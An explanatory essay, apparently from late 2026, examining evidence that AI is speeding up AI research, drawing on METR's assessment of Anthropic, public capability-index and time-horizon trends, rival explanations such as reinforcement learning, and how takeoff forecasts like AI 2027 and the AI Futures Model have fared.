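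METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully exclude a jump caused by scale. Mythos Preview might have used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while the Opus models around it used less than it predicted. Compute would then have grown no faster over the whole period, but the first model to catch up with the trend would have made a sudden gain.

The internal points are also less independent than they look. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same model. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. dprkay tentatively concludes that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times as fast. If so, the pace was still rising in the autumn. With error bars this large, however,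 the data could also fit a single smooth curve, or even a straight line with some noise.

### A speed-up while people are still needed

METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the parts of model training that matter most. AI was still mainly helping people do research, though some researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it could soon make such contributions on its own.

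If METR is right about AI's contribution, AI has measurably sped up research before full automation, at least at one company. Good gave partnerships of people and computers no part in designing the next machine, but at Anthropic they seem to have changed the pace of progress already. This favours Christiano's and Davidson's accounts of the early loop. Some of METR's lower estimates would also support this conclusion. If the total acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80 per cent of it, progress would be about 24 per cent faster than without AI. AI's effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation only near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.1.

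In May, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR asked for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning, and much of what it studied in the autumn was of this kind.

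The assessment is much weaker evidence about self-acceleration, because one year of noisy scores can't show whether each gain is leading to a larger one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck, which makes continued acceleration more likely. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR searched.

### A tenfold uplift for researchers

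Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the labour uplift that a doubled pace implies for Anthropic's researchers. The simple conversion gives an uplift of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because Anthropic had already been using up easy ideas faster for several months. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have produced the same speed-up.

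Cotra's estimate depends on METR's central figures, and other figures in METR's range can give very different answers. The table applies the same simple conversion to several of METR's figures. It assumes that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, that software supplies between half and two thirds of normal progress, and that labour and experiment compute count equally. It leaves out her upward adjustment for ideas having become harder to find.

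| Total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR would not be surprised) | 1.24 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.32 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 2 (central judgement) | 1.8 | 4.8 to 6.8 |
| 3 (METR would not be surprised) | 2.6 | 12 to 18 |

Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, based on Anthropic's code output in the spring, fits the second row much better than the third. His figure covers only coding agents, and Anthropic had better models by October, so Cotra's higher estimate could still be right. But for both to be right, uplift must have risen very quickly in a few months, or AI must help a great deal with work other than coding. A simpler possibility is that AI's effect on overall progress is smaller than METR's central estimates imply.

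Cotra points out that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. If they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, as developers in METR's first trial did, they would still be about eight times as fast. But they may also have counted work that nobody would have done without AI. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so their agreement with Cotra's calculation shouldn't make us much more confident in it.

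### Whether the loop will accelerate itself

METR's report changed many people's expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions people might draw from METR's report. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they thought. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after that, even if computing power stays fixed.

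He thinks the evidence for the first conclusion is strong. AI already speeds up research more than he had expected, so full automation is closer, and the models are also improving faster. He thinks the evidence for the second is moderate, and to explain why he divides the feedback loop into three stages. Higher scores on a capability index lead to more AI research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort, and more effort leads to higher scores.

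The loop accelerates only if its three stages together turn a gain in score into a larger further gain. Suppose every ten-point gain in score doubles research labour twice, each doubling of labour produces half a doubling of research effort because compute is scarce, and each doubling of effort raises the score by five points. A ten-point gain then leads to one doubling of effort and a further gain of only five points, so the effect dies out. If labour doubles three times instead of twice, the further gain is 7.5 points, which is still too small for the loop to sustain itself. If each doubling of labour also produced 0.6 doublings of effort, and each doubling of effort raised the score by six points, the further gain would be 10.8 points and the loop would sustain itself.

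Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he had not expected a gain of that size to bring so much extra labour. His revised view depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, as METR believes.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. In the first version of his essay, on 12 November, he wrote that METR's result ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he softened this to say that it counted against the most extreme view, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that scarce compute limits progress to several times today's pace, and a doubled pace can't test that more moderate view. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs. If so, a laboratory with fixed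 compute could run out of useful discoveries to make, however many AI researchers it had.

Davidson's third stage is about how much progress a given amount of research effort brings. If some of Anthropic's acceleration came from a productive new method such as RL, then research effort has been producing more progress than he thought. He argues that the acceleration must have come from somewhere, so sceptics about the first stage, who doubt that AI caused it, can't simply dismiss it. They should instead become more optimistic about the third stage.

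He makes an exception if hiring or experiment compute also started to grow much faster. Those inputs could then explain the acceleration without any of the three stages being stronger than he had thought. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much compute its researchers had for experiments before and after October 2025.

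## Whether public capability trends already contain the feedback

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic, but anyone can look up public benchmark scores, which cover all the large developers and go back several years. The feedback loop could have started even though these scores have mostly risen smoothly, because its early effects would be too small to see.

Suppose AI adds 5 per cent to the pace of progress today, and this addition doubles every six months. The first year then produces as much progress as 1.11 years without AI, and the second as much as 1.43 years. By the end of the second year, progress is 1.8 times as fast as without AI.

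The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so feedback would add only 1.5 points in the first year. That is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores of recent leading models, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of roughly three points on either side. The extra gain would reach three points after 17 months, when AI would already be making progress 35 per cent faster. Feedback would also make a time horizon that normally doubles every four months grow tenfold in the first year instead of eightfold, but estimates of time horizons are far too rough to show the difference. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

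### Two straight lines or one curve

The public capability curves have bent upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

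They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so they judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. They fitted it to the early data, compared its forecast with the next six months of results, added one more observation and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and checked whether leaving out a few observations changed which curve predicted best.

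On every measure except WeirdML, progress since 2023 was clearly faster than a single straight line would suggest. The best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. The difference matters for the feedback loop because a new training method could raise the pace just once, while growing feedback would keep raising it.

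The dates of such changes are also uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that ECI progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Those models could still have caused the change. If they brought a sudden jump in scores, a fitted line with a single bend would have to start rising faster before their release to reach the higher scores.

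The best public score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Whether this growth accelerated depends on where the period is split. Splitting it at GPT-5 gives nearly the same rate on both sides, 14.8 points a year before and 14.9 after. Splitting it at GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months later and scored only 0.3 points higher, gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, an acceleration of 42 per cent.

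Scores have since risen faster. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, compared with about 169 if the pace up to June had continued. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the earlier trend but is only one data point. The difference equals about four months of progress, but scores can change by several points after a release. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's Astra at 166, but by November Epoch AI's figure was 169. Lee also scored the model separately on mathematics (170) and software engineering (164), so a different mix of tests could raise or lower its overall score by the equivalent of months of progress.

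### A shorter doubling time

METR measures time horizons on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In its first estimate, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025.

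In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the new doubling time at about three months for models from 2025, or four months if models from 2024 are included. At the midpoint, 3.5 months, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold at the old rate.

By then the best models were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its set of tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still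 improving exponentially.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

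Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's horizon was already over two hours, so recent doublings have probably required more improvement than some earlier ones. If so, the shorter doubling time understates the acceleration.

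*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI capability has the same problem as Anthropic's index, whose points have no natural size. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight grows steadily on a logarithmic scale but accelerates in hours. Deciding whether growth is steady or accelerating therefore requires an independent reason to prefer one scale.

If the bend came only from the scale, every company's scores should bend at the same level. But nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, at a level more than ten points higher. Something probably did change at each company, although the size of each speed-up still depends on the scale.

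### Rival causes of the speed-up

AI help with research is only one possible cause of the faster progress, and each of the others should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning (RL) | Faster gains from about 2024, mostly on tasks that a computer can check, until RL uses a large share of training compute |
| Faster growth in computing power | Scores speed up when compute growth speeds up |
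| One unusually large model | A jump in scores and in the price of using the model, then the old slope |
| Tuning models to benchmarks | Scores rise faster than practical usefulness or results on tests that companies ignore |
| AI help with research | More progress from the same staff and compute, and a growing effect as models improve |

Reinforcement learning (RL) best explains the acceleration around 2024. The three measures that sped up cover mainly programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL easy to use. WeirdML, which companies have not focused on in RL, showed no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a steady doubling time of 4.8 months for the time horizon, which rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that gain came within three months of 2024, when the horizon rose from 1.9 to 6.2 hours with OpenAI's first reasoning models. After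 that, it doubled only about every six and a half months.

If AI had been speeding up research in general, results on WeirdML should have improved faster too. But companies may have used AI mainly to improve coding and mathematics, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. WeirdML is therefore only moderate evidence that RL mattered more than AI's help with research up to early 2026.

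The compute used for RL can't keep growing as fast as it did at first. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training compute on RL can increase that tenfold with little effect on its total compute. Once RL takes up half the compute, the company can at most double it without buying more chips. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Even a temporary boost has lasting effects, since two years of doublings every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have.

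The slowdown hasn't shown up so far. RL may have had more room to grow than expected, or AI help with research may have started to make up for RL's diminishing gains. The scores alone fit both explanations.

Faster growth in computing power is a poor explanation for the speedup in scores across the industry. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, so compute growth slowed while scores rose faster. A single company could still have put a larger share of its chips into one model.

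Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue to check whether benchmark gains come from tuning models to the tests, because companies can tune a model to a test more easily than they can fool customers. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no single company's growth rate rises. If a company with revenue of 100 triples every year and one with revenue of 10 grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.8-fold in the second. Todd thinks this explains much of the increase in the growth rate, since Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI and making up more of the total.

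Leadership on the ECI can change in a similar way. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points, while the best score from any company rose by 9.4, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

METR's November tests also suggest that models do better on checkable tasks than on some other work that AI research needs. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore score much higher on an index and still be unable to do some of the work that a complete feedback loop requires.

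### Progress compared with inputs

The best way to separate AI help from other causes of progress is to compare progress with all its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that tripling efficiency raises an ECI score by about seven points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a ninefold annual rise in effective compute. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, in line with a range that *METR Time Horizons* cites, software progress must account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

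If scores then rose by 21 points in a year with the same growth in training compute, effective compute would have grown 27-fold and software efficiency nearly eightfold. Software research would clearly have sped up. To credit AI, one would still have to rule out more staff, more experiment compute and an unusually productive new method as the cause. Companies don't publish most of these figures, so the public can do only part of this calculation.

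Even that part is rough, because models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, which by the same conversion would mean that their effective compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, less than training compute alone usually grows. Either the training runs behind those models grew unusually slowly, or a point corresponded to a different increase in effective compute at the time.

### What the Mythos jump shows

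Todd described Claude Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's internal index as about six months of progress in two months. He considered four explanations: chance, a much larger training run, a general skill at long tasks that improves results across many benchmarks, and AI help with research. He thought chance or a larger training run most likely. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times as large.

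AI help was too weak to have caused most of the jump. Making six months of progress in two requires three times the normal pace. Under Redwood Research's weights, AI would have to make labour about 12 times as productive to reach that pace. In February, Anthropic's researchers had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made them only twice as productive, at the median. Greenblatt estimated that even Mythos raised productivity about 1.6-fold, which by Todd's calculation would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

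A sceptic can make the same point about the charts Anthropic published in June, which show code output and success on difficult tasks rising steeply with the new model. A larger model would write more code even if that code did not bring its successor any sooner, and faster coding does not make data centres open earlier. On this reading, the charts show what extra compute did for the model's abilities, and those abilities need not have sped up research.

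Faster research can partly replace chips, though, as long as researchers have enough compute to test their ideas. A larger training run also doesn't explain METR's finding that Anthropic's unreleased models went on to improve faster than the old rate. On the public index, Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the existing trend line in June, and scores clearly rose above it only in the autumn.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

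In September, the technology writer Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he sees no runaway acceleration in the data. He argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

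Naam's estimate implies a *k* of between 0.1 and 0.2, where *k* is Yudkowsky's term for the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before. An improvement worth one point would eventually lead to a total gain of only 1.11 to 1.25 points. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply a *k* of about 0.6 and a total gain of 2.5 points. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how much it already contributes.

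Naam is probably right that the public data up to September showed no runaway loop. The data are much weaker evidence about how strong the feedback was, since in the opening example the feedback was hard to see for well over a year. His point about maintaining the pace makes a straight line even harder to interpret. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows research by 20 per cent over a year, and AI makes researchers' progress 25 per cent faster, the two effects cancel out and the chart shows no change, even though progress would have slowed without AI.

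Naam wrote six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR's finding makes it less plausible that AI has only a very weak effect on research, at least at that company, but it doesn't refute his main claim, which is about whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. He also says that the subject needs better data and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### How far a trend can be extended

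If AI's help has been growing gradually, a recent trend already includes some of its effect, but extending the trend works best over short periods. At the end of the second year in the opening example, progress is 1.8 times as fast as without AI. A forecaster who assumes this pace will hold underestimates progress over the next three months by about 8 per cent, and over the next year by about a third. The forecast also requires that compute and staff keep growing as before, and that differences between the best models still show up in test scores.

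Fitting a straight line to both years gives a worse forecast, because the line averages the early pace with the later one. It predicts 1.27 years' worth of progress for the third year. The actual figure would be 1.8 if AI's contribution stops growing, and 2.7 if it keeps doubling every six months.

The old trend is also a poor guide to what progress would be like without AI. Measured against the average pace of the second year, the pace at the end of that year is only 1.26 times as fast, although AI is making progress 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. Extending a recent trend and then multiplying it by AI's full speed-up makes the opposite mistake, because it counts the AI help in the trend twice.

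Even a smooth history can't rule out a later change in how progress works. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that companies had greatly expanded RL and trained several models much larger than GPT-4 without any very large jumps. This is good evidence against jumps from similar expansions, but it is little help in predicting the effects of full automation, which no company has tried. Crossing the critical share would also barely show in the data at first.

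The time between one model and the next could also shrink. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Much smaller reductions would still matter. If each generation multiplies some measure of capability by 1.5, a six-month cycle gives 2.25-fold growth a year, and a one-month cycle gives about 130-fold. The gain per generation would probably shrink too, because researchers would have less time and compute for experiments in each cycle, but data from when training cycles were long can't show by how much.

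A long, smooth trend can also end in a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* points out that expanding compute at the present rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If companies spent less than that, progress could slow even as AI did more of the research than before.

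## Forecasts and expert surveys, and how they have fared

People who expect AI to speed up its own development have built models of how AI's help will grow, because they can't forecast the speed-up just by extending a trend. In most of these models, the speed-up rises gradually. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of the models' numbers.

### Davidson's model of step-by-step automation

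In his 2023 compute-centric model, Tom Davidson estimated the effective compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with the human brain. He then split AI research, on both hardware and software, into many tasks and assumed that the amount of effective compute AI would need varied by task.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces a later model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the share of tasks that AI can do, the computing power for running AI and the computing power for experiments determine how much research gets done. A growth equation like Jones's converts this research into more efficient software. Effective compute rises as a result, AI can do a few more tasks, and the calculation repeats.

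Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can do all of them. If he had started from the first automated task, every takeoff would have lasted decades, since computers have long done small parts of research. At 20 per cent, AI does enough to matter but people still do most of the work. The measure also doesn't depend on when takeoff happens, so two people can disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive and still agree that takeoff will last three years, roughly the model's estimate according to Alexander's summary.

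The length of takeoff depends mostly on how much harder the last tasks are than the first. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20 per cent of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help doubles the pace halfway through, it lasts three. But if doing all tasks takes only ten times as much effective compute, takeoff is over within a year even without AI's help.

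With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of around 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2025, Forethought expected software, chip design and chip production to go through separate gradual transitions, though it thought software's was the most likely to be sudden. Its estimates for chips come partly from interviews, in which people thought that an AI that designs chips and thinks 100 times as fast as humans could make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the next year. Chip production would probably speed up least at first. But a large speed-up in software could cause sudden automation in chip design and production, even if software's own transition had been gradual.

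### The multipliers of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a transition at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early in the story, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a week of work with AI brings as much progress as a week and a half without it (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026).

The forecast behind the story used a series of milestones. The first was a superhuman coder, an AI that could get as much done as a company would with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The next was an AI that could replace the best human researchers, and the last was superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would need and how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people four years would take six months if AI made progress eight times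 as fast on average.

The multiplier also rose between the milestones, so the process was gradual and no single milestone started the feedback loop. After the superhuman coder, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which would still look explosive to anyone watching. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take 4.2 months and the one after that 2.9, and any number of doublings would fit into 20 months.

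The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion (the date by which he gave it an even chance of happening) from 2027 to 2028. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

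### The AI Futures Model

The team's next model, published in December 2025, divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it can replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, it improves at what the team calls research taste, which means choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without them.

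The same formulas apply in all three stages, and the speed-up rises continuously before each milestone, but the limiting input changes. As coding gets easier, the supply of compute for experiments matters more, and better research taste helps because it gets more out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore tests whether better taste could make progress accelerate after full automation without extra coding or compute. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it couldn't, because each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of his simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 per cent they sped up at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

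With those settings, the superhuman coder arrived about five years later than in the old model. Two of those years came from a smaller AI speed-up before that milestone. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research output, the rate of software progress also doubled permanently, even though ideas get harder to find. A programming error had also made the early speed-ups too large. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting experiment compute as an input. The remaining year came from new estimates for other settings. After adjusting for what the model left out, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was 2030, and Lifland's was mid-2032.

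### What researchers and forecasters expected in 2025

In interviews, AI researchers mostly described a gradual start too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. They were asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like and how it would unfold.

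Seventeen of the participants expected AI to get better at programming first, then work more independently, and eventually make discoveries. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages: people first use AI to work faster but still oversee it, then AI does whole sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally AI runs complete research cycles. The participants disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

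Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The interviewers had defined an intelligence explosion as a process that becomes self-sustaining "past a certain point", so the question already included a threshold. They also invited 182 people to get 25 interviews, and chose some of them because they had written about self-improving AI. Asked about AI that can do AI research, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep it to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release it. If companies do keep it, steady internal progress could look like a jump to everyone else.

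The study builds on two smaller ones. Owen asked eight researchers how the tasks in AI research differ and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich and colleagues asked five what would limit progress if AI could do all of the research. Thirteen people are too few to show what the field as a whole believes, but their answers can suggest bottlenecks that a modeller has overlooked.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be triple the pace. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per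 cent.

METR then asked both groups how likely a tripled pace would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. But the experts thought a tripled pace more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They seem to have expected the largest effects only near full automation. That is closer to a threshold view than the interviews suggest, though eight people are a very small sample.

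The question is still open, because the two-year period can end as late as December 2028. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is below the required level and covers only one company. But if the industry's pace rose steadily from two to four times the old rate over two years, it would average three times that rate.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The AI Futures team began moving its forecasts earlier within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

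*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method extrapolates the excess of uplift over one, so that no speedup counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

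METR's assessment of Anthropic then pointed to a larger speed-up than any of them had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That figure follows if scores are rising 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, which was also much too low if METR is right.

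| Forecast | What it implied | How it looked in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, 2023 | AGI around 2040 | Compute and algorithms have improved faster than assumed |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast around April 2027 | About five months too late, if METR is right |
| METR's pilot, 2025 | 20 or 8 per cent chance of a tripled pace over two years before 2029 | Still open |
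| Greenblatt, for 2026 | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 | Well below METR's central estimate, but compatible with the low end of its range |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November | Much too low, if METR is right |

*AI 2027* does worse on most other measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities that *AI 2027* forecast had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those that AI at OpenAI and Google could complete with 80 per cent success.

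The speed-up may have arrived early even though agents could handle only much shorter tasks than the scenario required. This is possible if AI helps mainly by doing many small pieces of work that people put together, as METR's interviews suggest. But the mismatch is also a reason to doubt the size of the speed-up. The two kinds of evidence come from different companies, so they don't directly contradict each other.

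The forecasts did badly only if AI's contribution was large, which Tadepalli (2026) doubts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, it would be worth 49 times as many researchers under the square-root rule for duplicated work, so the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its research staff to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI. By the same rule, that implies AI made their work only 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

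If that were the whole effect, Greenblatt would have been slightly too optimistic and the August model would not have missed. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be slightly higher than 1.1.

Forecasts have missed in the other direction too. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Greenblatt argued was unlikely in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He will probably be right, since none of the tasks that Anthropic rated in August 2026 was fully automated. But a forecaster can be right that full automation is further away than a company claims and still underestimate how much AI will help before then. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her January forecasts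 of software-engineering ability for the whole of 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later.

### The November revisions, method by method

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of improvement, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
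| Labour uplift | Extends the exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Assumes that each point on the capability index multiplies uplift by a steadily growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software progress can keep accelerating itself | Some time in 2027 |
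| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's records or on METR's interpretation of them. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its index overstates recent progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The taste method gives a date in 2027 even assuming no further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

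The earliest date comes from filtering. The team ran many simulations with different settings and kept the few that had reached the observed speed-up. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on choosing between research proposals, in which the best model barely beat chance. Filtering is also limited to explanations that the model contains. If Anthropic's progress came partly from something else, such as unusually fast growth in experiment compute, filtering would overstate the role of AI's abilities. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both requirements.

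All of the team's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

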